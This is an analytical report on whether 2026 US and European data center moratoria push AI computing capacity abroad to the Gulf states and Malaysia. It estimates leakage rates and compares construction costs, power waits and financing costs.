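# Relocating AI data centers to the Gulf and other low-cost jurisdictions

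## Why AI companies are looking abroad for data center sites

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the world's known AI computing is in the United States. But during 2026, American states, counties and cities made new sites slower and more expensive to build, and grid operators in both the US and Europe have more requests for power than they can serve. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia are trying to attract these projects. In this report, "home" means the jurisdiction that restricts building, and "host" means the one that receives the data center. If a company can build in a host jurisdiction instead, a restriction at home changes where the computing happens but leaves the amount about the same. That matters to a county worried about its water and power bills,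 and much more to anyone who hopes to slow AI by limiting the machines it runs on.

### What a data center consists of

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Technicians mount them in servers, stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs cooling, either by air or by liquid piped close to the chips. It also needs a substation, transformers, backup power and fiber-optic cable to the outside world. Developers can fly the chips in, and a contractor can put up much the same shell in Texas or Malaysia. But a large supply of electricity has to exist at the site already, or the developer has to create it there, so debates about where to build are often about power.

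This is also why the industry measures the size of data centers in megawatts (MW), the rate at which a site can use electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Estimates of how many homes a gigawatt can power vary widely. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) gives a figure of about 750,000. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a Texas figure of 18,750 homes for 75 MW on a very hot day or a very cold night, or 250,000 per gigawatt.

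Strictly, capacity is the power a data center can supply to its computers, but published totals often count the power drawn by the whole site, which is higher because of cooling and losses. Live capacity is running now, while the pipeline includes projects that are under construction, firmly committed, or only announced so far. For scale, Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts those six at 618 MW, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

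How far a data center can be from its users depends on whether it trains AI models or runs them. In training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers that make up a single model. They exchange results constantly, so they have to sit close together or have extremely fast links between them, but the cluster as a whole can be almost any distance from the model's eventual users. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and each request makes a round trip between user and chip. Light in fiber covers roughly 200,000 kilometers a second, so a site 10,000 kilometers away adds about a tenth of a second. Someone waiting several seconds for a long written answer would hardly notice the delay, but someone talking to a voice assistant might. Considering only these physical limits, training is easier to move abroad than inference, though a fair amount of inference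 could move too.

### Where the computing is now

The United States hosts about 74.5% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 14.1%, according to Epoch AI figures that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cited in 2026. All other countries, including the Gulf states and all of Europe, share the remaining 11% or so. These figures measure computing performance, not megawatts. The firm didn't date them or estimate how many of the world's clusters they cover, and they can only include clusters that someone has identified. The ranking is reliable enough, but the exact percentages are less certain.

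Within the US, live capacity and pipeline sit in rather different places. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives July figures from the market intelligence firm Cleanview, which tracks large data centers of all kinds and not only those for AI:

| State | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17,378 | 36,406 |
| Texas | 7,036 | 98,633 |
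| New York | 205 | 9,797 |

Texas had about fourteen times as much data center capacity planned as operating. New York had almost none operating, so a moratorium there affects almost only unbuilt data centers.

### The queue for electricity

A developer who wants grid power files a request, and the grid operator studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the new load and what it would have to upgrade first. The time to power is the wait between choosing a site and receiving enough electricity to run it. Queues of these requests lengthen that wait, and they can overstate future demand because developers can request power in several places for a single project.

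Texas is the extreme case, with 474 GW of connection requests from large users in the queue of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid. That is more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served. Kern reports that the chair of the state's utility commission expects much of that load never to arrive. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, applicants must now prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests within Texas and accept disconnection in an emergency. According to KERA News, in September ERCOT provisionally admitted 362 large users, asking for 191.8 GW, to its first joint connection study and left out 373 others that wanted more than 300 GW.

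In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the interconnection queue, and ERCOT delayed the joint study (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Abbott paused new grid approvals during the audit, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits as well. After campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still getting through, the regulator suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

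The regulator resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost his re-election bid to Gina Hinojosa, but ERCOT's hold on grid approvals continued. ERCOT's audit report is due by December 10, and the utility commission will meet to discuss it on December 17. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from January 19 until the legislature passes protections. Developers cannot easily avoid these delays by generating their own power. About half of the planned Texas capacity would generate at least some of its own power, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), but those projects need air permits, which the September pause also froze.

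The grid is the usual obstacle in Europe too. Great Britain's system operator has been reordering its long connection queue so that projects ready to build move ahead of speculative ones. Denmark's grid operator has limited new large connections. Dublin and Amsterdam curbed data centers years earlier.

### Moratoria, state by state

A moratorium is a temporary halt to permits, grid connections or construction, and its legal form determines how much it covers. Maine came close to passing the first statewide moratorium. Its legislature approved LD 307, which would have blocked new data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She objected only that the bill made no exception for a $550 million project in the former mill town of Jay, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The legislature failed to override the veto, so Maine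 has no moratorium. Mills then signed a law that bars data centers from the state's business development tax incentives and set up an advisory council, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

New York was the first to pause permits for large data centers, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14. The order bars the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers able to use 50 MW or more. This is narrower than the halt to construction described in headlines. Applications the department had already deemed complete can go ahead, as can projects that need only local approvals, and medical, educational and some research uses are exempt. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* notes that the order sets no end date and runs until state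 officials finish an environmental impact statement. The same article puts data center requests in the state's grid queue at nearly 12 GW in May.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a one-year moratorium at a 20 MW threshold and separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul by December 2 and that supporters were rallying for her to sign it.

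Oregon has gone further than New York in one respect, because its governor's directive, as reported, sets no size threshold. In October Governor Tina Kotek told regulators to stop issuing air and water permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027, extending an earlier halt on state-owned land (KLCC, *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium*, 2026). The pause was still in place in December, when her advisers recommended shorter tax breaks and a requirement for 100% clean energy (Baumhardt, *Oregon Governor's Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*).

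Cities and counties have moved faster than states. Four companies sought to build five data centers in Seattle with a combined maximum draw of 369 MW, about a third of the city's daily energy use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Two withdrew after a public outcry. The city has since adopted a moratorium on new sites while it studies their effects, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. The article also notes that developers elsewhere have challenged such measures in court and that several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced theirs. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 localities that had approved pauses by late July.

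In the November midterm elections, the winning candidates for governor in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had all promised to stop or pause data center construction. Voters also approved, or looked set to approve, 46 local measures that hold up development, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). Most of the governors' promises have not yet become policy. In Ohio, for instance, Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature, and the incoming governor has not said whether she would act by executive order.

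### Stopping, delaying and charging more

Very few of these measures stop building permanently. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban in June. According to Stock and Thornton, at least 17 of the November ballot measures are outright bans on large data centers. Such a ban ends a project at that site but doesn't apply in the next county.

The state moratoria delay data center projects, but two sets of figures published within three weeks of each other suggest very different amounts of delay. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, found 158.6 GW of planned capacity in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Rystad Energy, a consultancy, expects the pauses to push back about 3 GW in its base case, which assumes that Texas introduces a new moratorium in January and lifts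 it by September 2027.

The two figures are compatible because Thomas counted everything that developers have announced but not started, while Rystad first excluded most of the speculative projects. Of the 300 GW announced nationwide for 2027 to 2030, Rystad expects 121 GW to be built. Only 16% of that expected capacity still needs an approval that a politician could withhold, and about half of what developers plan for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on. If the pauses last another year, the delay grows to more than 10 GW, and installed capacity at the end of 2029 comes to about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Ordinary slow construction disrupts the schedule more, pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

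Rystad's forecast depends on the assumption that agencies issue approvals about two months after a pause ends. If the backlog lasted six to eight months, the base-case delay would rise to about 7 GW. Rystad also assumes that all the delayed projects eventually get built, so its model can't be used to predict whether some would leave.

Measures that raise developers' costs draw fewer protesters and may last longer. Rystad reports that from January, Virginia will require large power users to commit to 14 years of grid service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A 500 MW campus could have to post as much as $750 million before it starts operating. Similar rules already apply in states with more than half of planned US capacity. National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026) reports that New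 York's economic development agency has suggested a community contribution of $1 million per megawatt. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* lists laws in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey that shield other customers from the cost of serving data centers, and freezes on tax incentives in Arizona, Illinois and Ohio. A company with a paying customer can probably absorb such charges, but a developer still hoping to find a tenant may not be able to. Rystad expects the rules to weigh mostly on these speculative projects.

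### Where the prevented capacity goes

When a restriction keeps a data center from opening on schedule, the planned capacity may be lost, delayed or moved to another state. Some will surely be lost, because some projects exist only as duplicate requests and would never have been built. Rystad expects nearly all of it to arrive late. Digital Realty, a large operator, told Reuters that New York's order would likely push investment out of the state. TechRadar's *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* reports that officials in Umatilla, Oregon, fear that some of the more than $5 billion of projects planned there will be abandoned or go elsewhere. The company and the officials both have an interest in ending the pauses, so their predictions warrant some caution.

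A developer turned away in New York could still build elsewhere in the United States instead of going abroad, as long as other states stay open. States with no statewide pause and no change of regulator, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana, hold about half of the capacity that Rystad expects but that developers have yet to start.

Data center capacity blocked by a local restriction may never be built, or it may be built later, in another state, or abroad. Politicians like to invoke the last possibility. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two North Carolina legislators who, arguing against local moratoria, warned that what their state refuses would go up somewhere else: "Maybe Virginia. Maybe overseas." Those two destinations have very different consequences for the total amount of AI computing and for who controls it,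 so it matters how much blocked capacity falls under each of the four outcomes.

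## What counts as leakage and how to measure it

Leakage is capacity that companies build abroad because a restriction stopped or delayed them at home. The term comes from climate economics, where it describes emissions that fall in a country with strict rules and rise in countries without them. For data centers, the leakage rate L compares what hosts gain with what home loses:

L = capacity added abroad because of the restriction ÷ capacity the restriction prevented at home

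World capacity falls by whatever the hosts don't replace:

Net reduction = (1 − L) × capacity prevented at home

If L is zero, none of the capacity blocked at home is built elsewhere, and if L is 100%, the same amount of computing runs under a different government. L can exceed 100%, for instance if a company that planned 500 MW at home signs for 700 MW abroad because the host country has more land and power.

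### What doesn't count

A host country might have built the data center anyway. Gulf governments have their own AI plans, and American cloud companies want sites near their foreign customers. Capacity that would have been built regardless doesn't belong in the formula, even if it opens just after a moratorium at home. *Resolved*, a guide for students debating a federal moratorium, claims that a halt would relocate most large data centers. It also relays an argument from *Foreign Policy* that Gulf computing expands total Western capacity because shortages of energy and capital already limit American building. These claims are in tension, because the more Gulf capacity would have been built without a moratorium, the less of it a moratorium can have caused.

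Moves within the home country don't count as leakage either, which complicates the calculation for a state or county. Suppose a state blocks 1,000 MW, and developers build 700 MW of it in other states and 100 MW abroad. The rest is never built. The country loses 300 MW, so L is 100 ÷ 300, or 33%, and the world shortfall is 200 MW. Dividing by 1,000 MW would give an L of 10%, and the second formula would then give a world shortfall of 900 MW instead of 200 MW.

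A national halt would prevent most of these domestic moves, but probably not all. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would cover expansions as well as new sites. According to *Resolved*, it applies to facilities used for AI at scale, and to those above 20 MW with either very power-dense racks or advanced liquid cooling. The guide predicts that a federal moratorium would lead to more small data centers in the United States and more large ones elsewhere.

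A delayed project is harder to classify. If a data center opens at home two years late, final capacity is unchanged, but the world has less computing for those two years. Whether a halt delays projects or cancels them depends partly on how it ends. The halt in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no expiry date and would last until Congress passed safeguards on AI, jobs, power prices and the environment.

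### Gigawatts and gigawatt-years

One way to include time is to count gigawatt-years, where one gigawatt-year is 1 GW of capacity available for one year. For example, a national halt might prevent 10 GW, while companies build 1 GW abroad on the original schedule and another 3 GW a year late.

| Year | Prevented at home | Running abroad because of the halt | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GW | 1 GW | 10% |
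| 2 | 10 GW | 4 GW | 40% |
| 3 | 10 GW | 4 GW | 40% |
| All three | 30 GW-years | 9 GW-years | 30% |

Measured by final capacity, L is 40% and the world is 6 GW short. Measured over the three years, L is 30% and the world has lost 21 GW-years of computing. The first measure suits questions about how much computing will exist in the end, and the second suits questions about how much a halt slows AI development in the meantime.

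In general, a foreign project with capacity a (in GW) that opens d years late recovers a × (T − d) GW-years over a period of T years. L is the sum of these amounts for all the foreign projects, divided by the prevented capacity times T. For the same halt, L rises to 37% when measured over ten years, because a year of delay is a smaller share of a longer period.

The example assumes that the halt lasts throughout. If home lifted it after year three and developers then built the full 10 GW there, the 4 GW abroad would still exist, and the world could end up with more capacity than without the halt. Developers would more likely build somewhat less at home, but the capacity that a temporary halt pushes to a host can be permanent.

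### Why L is hard to observe

Calculating L requires knowing how much the home country and the host countries would each have built without the restriction. Nobody can observe either number, and project lists are a poor substitute.

Lists of planned projects in the home country include a lot of capacity that would never have been built, which is why Rystad's forecast leaves out more than half of what developers have announced. *Resolved* cites a former Google grid engineer who estimates that speculative connection requests outnumber real data centers by five to ten times, and an Oxford Economics study of Australia's queue in which about six of every seven megawatts were "phantom." It cautions that the first figure is one person's estimate and that Amazon's cloud business commissioned the Australian study. Even plans that sound firm can fall behind schedule. *AI Bottlenecks* (The Transcript,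 2026) reported in early September that companies had delivered only about 5 GW of the roughly 16 GW of AI capacity announced for the US in 2026.

Announcements abroad have the same weakness, and they usually make leakage look bigger than it is. The headline figure for a foreign campus covers every planned phase, including those without financing or power. It also includes capacity the host would have attracted anyway. And a company fighting a moratorium at home has an incentive to blame it for a foreign project it had already chosen for other reasons. Suppose hosts announce 8 GW in the year after our 10 GW halt. If 4 GW of that was coming regardless and half of the rest never gets built, only 2 GW is leakage and L is 20%. Counting everything announced would put L at 80%.

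Exaggerated plans at home have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. If the 10 GW of blocked projects would have produced only 4 GW, the same 2 GW abroad means an L of 50% rather than 20%. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A better estimate would count only capacity that is running, and would compare the host's growth after the restriction with its earlier trend and with growth in similar places that had no particular connection to the home jurisdiction. A foreign project whose contracts predate the restriction can't be leakage from it unless the company saw the restriction coming. The best evidence is a company that loses a site at home and then opens a similar one abroad for the same customers. Singapore's moratorium and the later growth of Johor, just across the Malaysian border, come closest to a measured case. The American measures of 2026 are too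 recent for such a comparison.

### Scarce chips and scarce sites

Without good measurements, the best guide to L is what limits the total amount of AI computing. A data center needs both chips and a powered site, meaning a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them, and the scarcer of the two sets the total.

Suppose that in one year chipmakers ship enough chips to fill 30 GW of data centers. Home has 24 GW of new powered sites and the hosts have 10 GW, so 4 GW of sites abroad stay empty. Home then halts 10 GW. Companies fill the remaining 14 GW at home and all 10 GW abroad. Home has lost 10 GW, the hosts have gained 4 GW, and L is 40%. A halt of only 3 GW would have had an L of 100%, because the hosts had room for all the displaced chips. So in the short run:

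L = spare powered sites abroad ÷ capacity prevented at home, up to a maximum of 100%

If chips are scarce and hosts have plenty of spare powered sites, L approaches 100% because the halt removes places to put chips, but factories still make just as many and sellers redirect them. If powered sites are scarce everywhere, L starts near zero because there is nowhere else to install the displaced chips. L also depends on the size of the restriction, so evidence that small restrictions leak completely doesn't show that a national halt would.

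Chip supply can be redirected quickly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a case from March 2026. When uncertainty about regulation stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity it had reserved for H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. That shift favored American buyers, but a halt on American data centers could send chips abroad in the same way. Buyers can also change where their chips go quite late, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction.

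When sites are the scarce input, L rises only as fast as hosts can build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that it takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the UAE, the fastest of the ten countries studied. Suppose hosts have no spare sites, start replacing every blocked gigawatt on the first day of the halt and finish all of them 22 months later. Over three years, the replacement capacity would run for 14 of the 36 months, so L would be about 39%, even though L measured by final capacity would be 100%. The 39% is a high estimate, because the 22 months exclude early planning and land permits, and a rush to build 10 GW at once would probably take longer than a single project.

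In the meantime, companies could store the chips they can't use, or order fewer. CNAS points out that a company expecting a power shortage buys fewer chips, which weakens the case for new chip factories. A long halt could therefore shrink the supply of chips available to redirect, and L would rise more slowly than the hosts' construction alone would indicate.

A spare site abroad is also useful only for work that can run there. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, model inference requests that can run at a distant site if the reply still arrives in time, the law allows it, the system there can handle the request and the site has room. Moving a request can also require extra work, such as copying data or recomputing the context of a long conversation. Luo and Yang define relocatable inference demand as the energy used by requests that run outside their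 local region, divided by the energy used by all requests. Their simulation is stylized, so it illustrates which kinds of work are easier to move but doesn't estimate how much real demand could move. The need to keep some requests local may not lower L much at first, because the US has a lot of live capacity that companies could reserve for those requests while sending the rest abroad.

### Which constraint mattered in 2026

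At the start of the year, the evidence that chips were scarce was strong. In January C. C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, said cloud companies had told him that they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and that their bottleneck was now TSMC's silicon (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). In March Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) predicted in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for two years, because it first had to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. They expected AI to take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's key production lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027, displacing chips for phones and PCs. In May CNAS reached a similar view and also pointed to a shortage of memory chips, which come mainly from three companies.

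Others disagreed. Roland Berger, a consultancy, published *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) in the same month as the SemiAnalysis article by Chiam and colleagues. In May an article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, described projects in many regions waiting for electricity and grid approval while hardware was available. By autumn Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI data centers, was telling investors that power and cooling constrained AI more than chips did, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called power "one of the major bottlenecks," according to Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*.

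Some of these speakers have a commercial interest in their claims. Musk was promoting a plan to make turbine parts in-house, and a chipmaker has reason to reassure investors that customers want all it can produce. But their companies' plans and spending are consistent with what they said. SpaceX aims to add 20 GW of power and cooling next year to support about 13 GW of computing, a wide margin against running short of sites. Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly to secure memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

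The most recent statements suggest that chips and powered sites are both scarce. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply and that land, power and buildings were critical too (IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has warned that several chipmakers are basing their plans on orders from the same few customers, and that there are limits to how fast data centers can be deployed (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*). If he is right, the shortage of chips could be followed by a shortage of sites as chip factories expand. The main constraint also differs by company. CNAS notes that Microsoft was still most worried about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had shifted from power to chips.

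Leakage depends mainly on whether anyone abroad has empty powered sites, which a company's statements about its own shortages don't show. CNAS qualifies its own argument by noting that executives who call chips the tightest constraint are already counting on data centers in allied countries, and that cutting off exports to those countries might make powered sites the bottleneck again. Cutting off sites in the US might have the same effect, since the US hosts most of the world's known AI computing. A small restriction in 2026 probably reduced the world's computing only slightly, because the chips could go elsewhere, most likely to another state. A national halt could easily displace more chips than the spare sites abroad can hold, and that shortage of sites would keep L low, at least for the first two years or so.

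### The comparison with carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When a country puts a price on carbon, making steel or cement there becomes more expensive, and some production may move to countries without such a price. Branger and Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies and found that leakage rates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, when there was no charge on carbon-intensive imports. A 14% rate means that emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tons for every 100 tons avoided at home.

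These results, including the 14 tons, come from simulations of the world economy rather than direct observation. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender 2021) used recorded changes in energy prices across sectors and countries, and still described the leakage rate as subject to significant uncertainty. A more recent review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found that simulations made in advance generally predict some leakage, but that estimates vary widely between schemes. Predicted rates are typically lower when the rules cover a larger share of world emissions or include measures against leakage. The equivalent for data centers would be more countries restricting construction together, or a home government restricting what its companies can do abroad.

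The 14% figure itself doesn't carry over, because carbon can leak in two ways. Factories can move, or a country that burns less fuel can push down the world price so that other countries burn more. Chips resemble fuel in this second case: a halt at home leaves more of them for everyone else. A simple market model gives the result:

L = d ÷ (d + s)

Here d is how much more foreign buyers purchase when the price falls by a small amount, and s is how much less producers make in response to the same fall. Oil and coal producers cut output when prices drop, so s is well above zero and some of the reduction lasts. Chip factories already running at full capacity with a backlog of orders would hardly cut output, so s is close to zero and L is close to 100%. But if foreign buyers have no powered sites, they have no use for extra chips at any price, so d and L are both zero.

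A developer facing a moratorium also has more reason to leave than most of the firms in the carbon models, because it cannot legally build at home. A carbon price adds to the cost of each ton of steel, but a manufacturer can often pay it and stay.

Governments have more control over where chips go than over fuel or steel production. TSMC and a few memory makers supply nearly all the parts, and a host country that can't buy from them has few alternatives. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. A steelmaker can leave Europe without the EU's permission, but many shipments of advanced AI chips need an American export license. The US government could therefore hold L well below the level the market alone would produce, or raise it by approving exports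 freely.

AI hardware also ages much faster than a steel mill, which can run for decades. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to New Street Research figures cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A chip that spends a year in a warehouse waiting for power has lost between a sixth and a third of its useful life, so even short delays permanently reduce the computing it can do. Fast replacement also makes leakage easier to reverse. If the home jurisdiction lifts its halt, a company can install its next generation of chips there and leave the building and substation in the host jurisdiction unused.

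## What a company gains by building abroad: cost, speed and distance

Spare sites abroad cause leakage only if companies want to use them. Chips are the largest expense in an AI data center, but their price gives a company little reason to move. The same few suppliers serve every country, so a server costs about as much in Abu Dhabi as in Texas, apart from a US tariff on some chips that pass through the US on their way abroad. The costs of buildings, electricity, financing and cooling vary more by location. The wait for power also varies, and getting it a few months sooner can be worth more than several years of cheap electricity.

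### The building

Turner & Townsend, a British consultancy, estimates each year what a typical 60 MW data center costs to build in 62 markets. The estimates include the building and its electrical and cooling systems, but not land, utility works or computing equipment. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026) reports the estimates for the Gulf, Exame's *Construir data center em SP sai 22% mais barato* (2026) reports those for Northern Virginia and Silicon Valley, and UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* gives the one for Dallas.

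| Market | Construction cost per watt, 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE | $9.20 |
| Qatar | $9.80 |
| Dallas | $10.51 |
| Saudi Arabia | $10.80 |
| Northern Virginia | $11.80 |
| Silicon Valley | $15.01 |

A 1 GW data center costs $2.6 billion less in the UAE than in Northern Virginia. A company could save half of that by moving to Dallas instead, if Texas were approving new grid connections. Saudi Arabia is slightly more expensive than Dallas.

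Malaysia isn't especially cheap to build in by American standards. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) lists Kuala Lumpur at $11.37 per watt in the 2025 edition of the ranking, when Northern Virginia was at $10.92. Malaysia is cheaper than Singapore, which was at $14.53.

The Gulf figures probably understate the region's costs a little. They describe air-cooled buildings, and EnterpriseAM points out that much of the region needs liquid cooling, which costs more. Other estimates also show a smaller gap. The rating agency S&P, using figures from 451 Research, puts average costs for 2026 to 2030 at $11 million per megawatt in the UAE, $12 million in Europe, and $13 million in both Saudi Arabia and North America (Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026)). By those estimates, Saudi Arabia has no cost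 advantage. Some of the American premium comes from the boom, because developers are competing for the same contractors. A long halt would free some of those contractors and might bring the premium down.

### Electricity and the wait for it

According to S&P, average energy prices in the Gulf are well below global averages. These averages don't show what a 1 GW campus would pay, because customers of that size usually negotiate their own contracts and seldom publish the terms. Public tariffs in the US, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are therefore a weak basis for comparison, so the example below uses a range of price gaps.

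American power isn't necessarily expensive, even where it is hard to get. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models data center costs around the world and finds that regions with connection delays generally have higher energy costs, but that in the US, China and Norway such regions can have lower ones. These regions have the energy but lack the transmission lines to deliver more of it. The paper estimates that a large data center takes one to two years to build and a new transmission line takes four to eight. It gives current waits for a grid connection of five to seven years in Northern Virginia and reports that some in the United Kingdom exceed a decade.

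Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months for the UAE, which looks very short next to those waits. The comparison is imperfect, because the 22 months run from project approval to working chips, and Northern Virginia is among the worst places in the US to get power. In Turner & Townsend's worldwide survey, 52% of respondents said a grid connection takes one to two years and 32% said more than two. Good estimates for Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are harder to find. S&P expects most new Saudi capacity to arrive only late in the decade, which suggests that building there is slower than in the UAE.

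The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) attributes the UAE's speed more to coordination than to cheap energy. State-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a developer doesn't have to wait behind other companies' projects. This appeal predates the American moratoria, so some of the Gulf's growth isn't leakage. In late 2024, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the newsletter Transformer that Gulf states had the expertise, supply chains and lighter permitting to build power plants quickly.

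However, the UAE doesn't have several gigawatts of spare generating capacity. All its data centers together used about 3 of the 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity the country consumed in 2025, and a single 1 GW campus at full load would use almost three times as much as they did. Two new projects could together supply about two large campuses. One combines solar panels and batteries to provide 1 GW around the clock from 2027, at a cost of $6.1 billion. The other is a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centers, with $980 million in financing. If a national halt in the US sent 10 GW of data center demand to the UAE at once, most of those data centers would have to wait for power there too.

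Foreign companies also have less choice in the kind of power they buy. At home, many cloud companies meet their clean-energy commitments by contracting directly with wind or solar farms. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, told The National that the UAE doesn't yet allow such contracts.

### A 1 GW example

To see how price and delay compare, take a site that supplies 1 GW to its computers and runs at full load all year. Assume it draws 1.18 watts in total for every watt that reaches a computer. Its annual electricity use is:

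1 GW × 1.18 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.3 TWh

If electricity abroad is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, the company saves about $310 million a year.

Now assume the site holds $30 billion of chips and other computing equipment, which loses its value evenly over five years. That is $500 million a month. If the equipment sits idle for three months because the power is late, the company loses $1.5 billion, or nearly five years of savings on electricity. Varying the assumptions one at a time gives:

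| Assumption | Electricity saving per year | Cost of three idle months |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $310 million | $1.5 billion |
| Price gap of 1 cent | $103 million | $1.5 billion |
| Price gap of 5 cents | $517 million | $1.5 billion |
| Average load of 70% | $217 million | $1.5 billion |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $310 million | $2.5 billion |
| Equipment lasts 6 years | $310 million | $1.25 billion |
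| Equipment costs $40 billion | $310 million | $2 billion |

In every row, three idle months cost more than two years of cheaper electricity would save. The 3-cent gap may also overstate the savings. Qu and colleagues find that moving data centers to the best available sites cuts energy costs by 17% to 20%. A 3-cent saving would be 20% only if the company paid 15 cents at home, well above what most large American customers pay.

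The $1.5 billion delay figure assumes the company has already bought the equipment. A company that knows in advance that its site will be late can order later or send the chips elsewhere. It still loses the income it would have earned during the delay, but it doesn't pay for idle machines. The figure therefore applies best to an unexpected delay near the end of construction, such as a sudden freeze on grid approvals. A company that knows it faces a five-year wait will probably look for another site before it orders anything.

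### Financing, heat and political risk

A small difference in the cost of capital could cancel the saving on electricity. A company that borrows an amount C at interest rate r and repays it in equal installments over N years pays each year:

C × r(1 + r)^N ÷ ((1 + r)^N − 1)

If the cost of the $30 billion of equipment is spread over five years and that of a $9.2 billion building at UAE prices over 20, raising the rate from 8% to 9% adds about $270 million a year, equal to nearly all of the $310 million. The rate could also be lower, because Gulf governments are eager to invest in AI. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who spoke to Transformer, described a lot of money "just waiting there." A state investor that accepts a lower return could be worth more to a developer than cheap power.

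Heat also raises costs. The Emirati telecom company du says its data centers draw 1.4 to 1.6 watts for each watt of computing at full load, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). If the 1 GW site in the example drew 1.5 watts per watt of computing in the UAE and 1.18 at home, and electricity cost 5 cents there and 8 cents at home, the annual saving would fall from $310 million to $170 million. New liquid-cooled buildings should be more efficient than du's average. For data centers in West Asia that generate their own power, Qu and colleagues estimate that water constraints add as much as $1.50 per watt to construction costs, or $1.5 billion for 1 GW.

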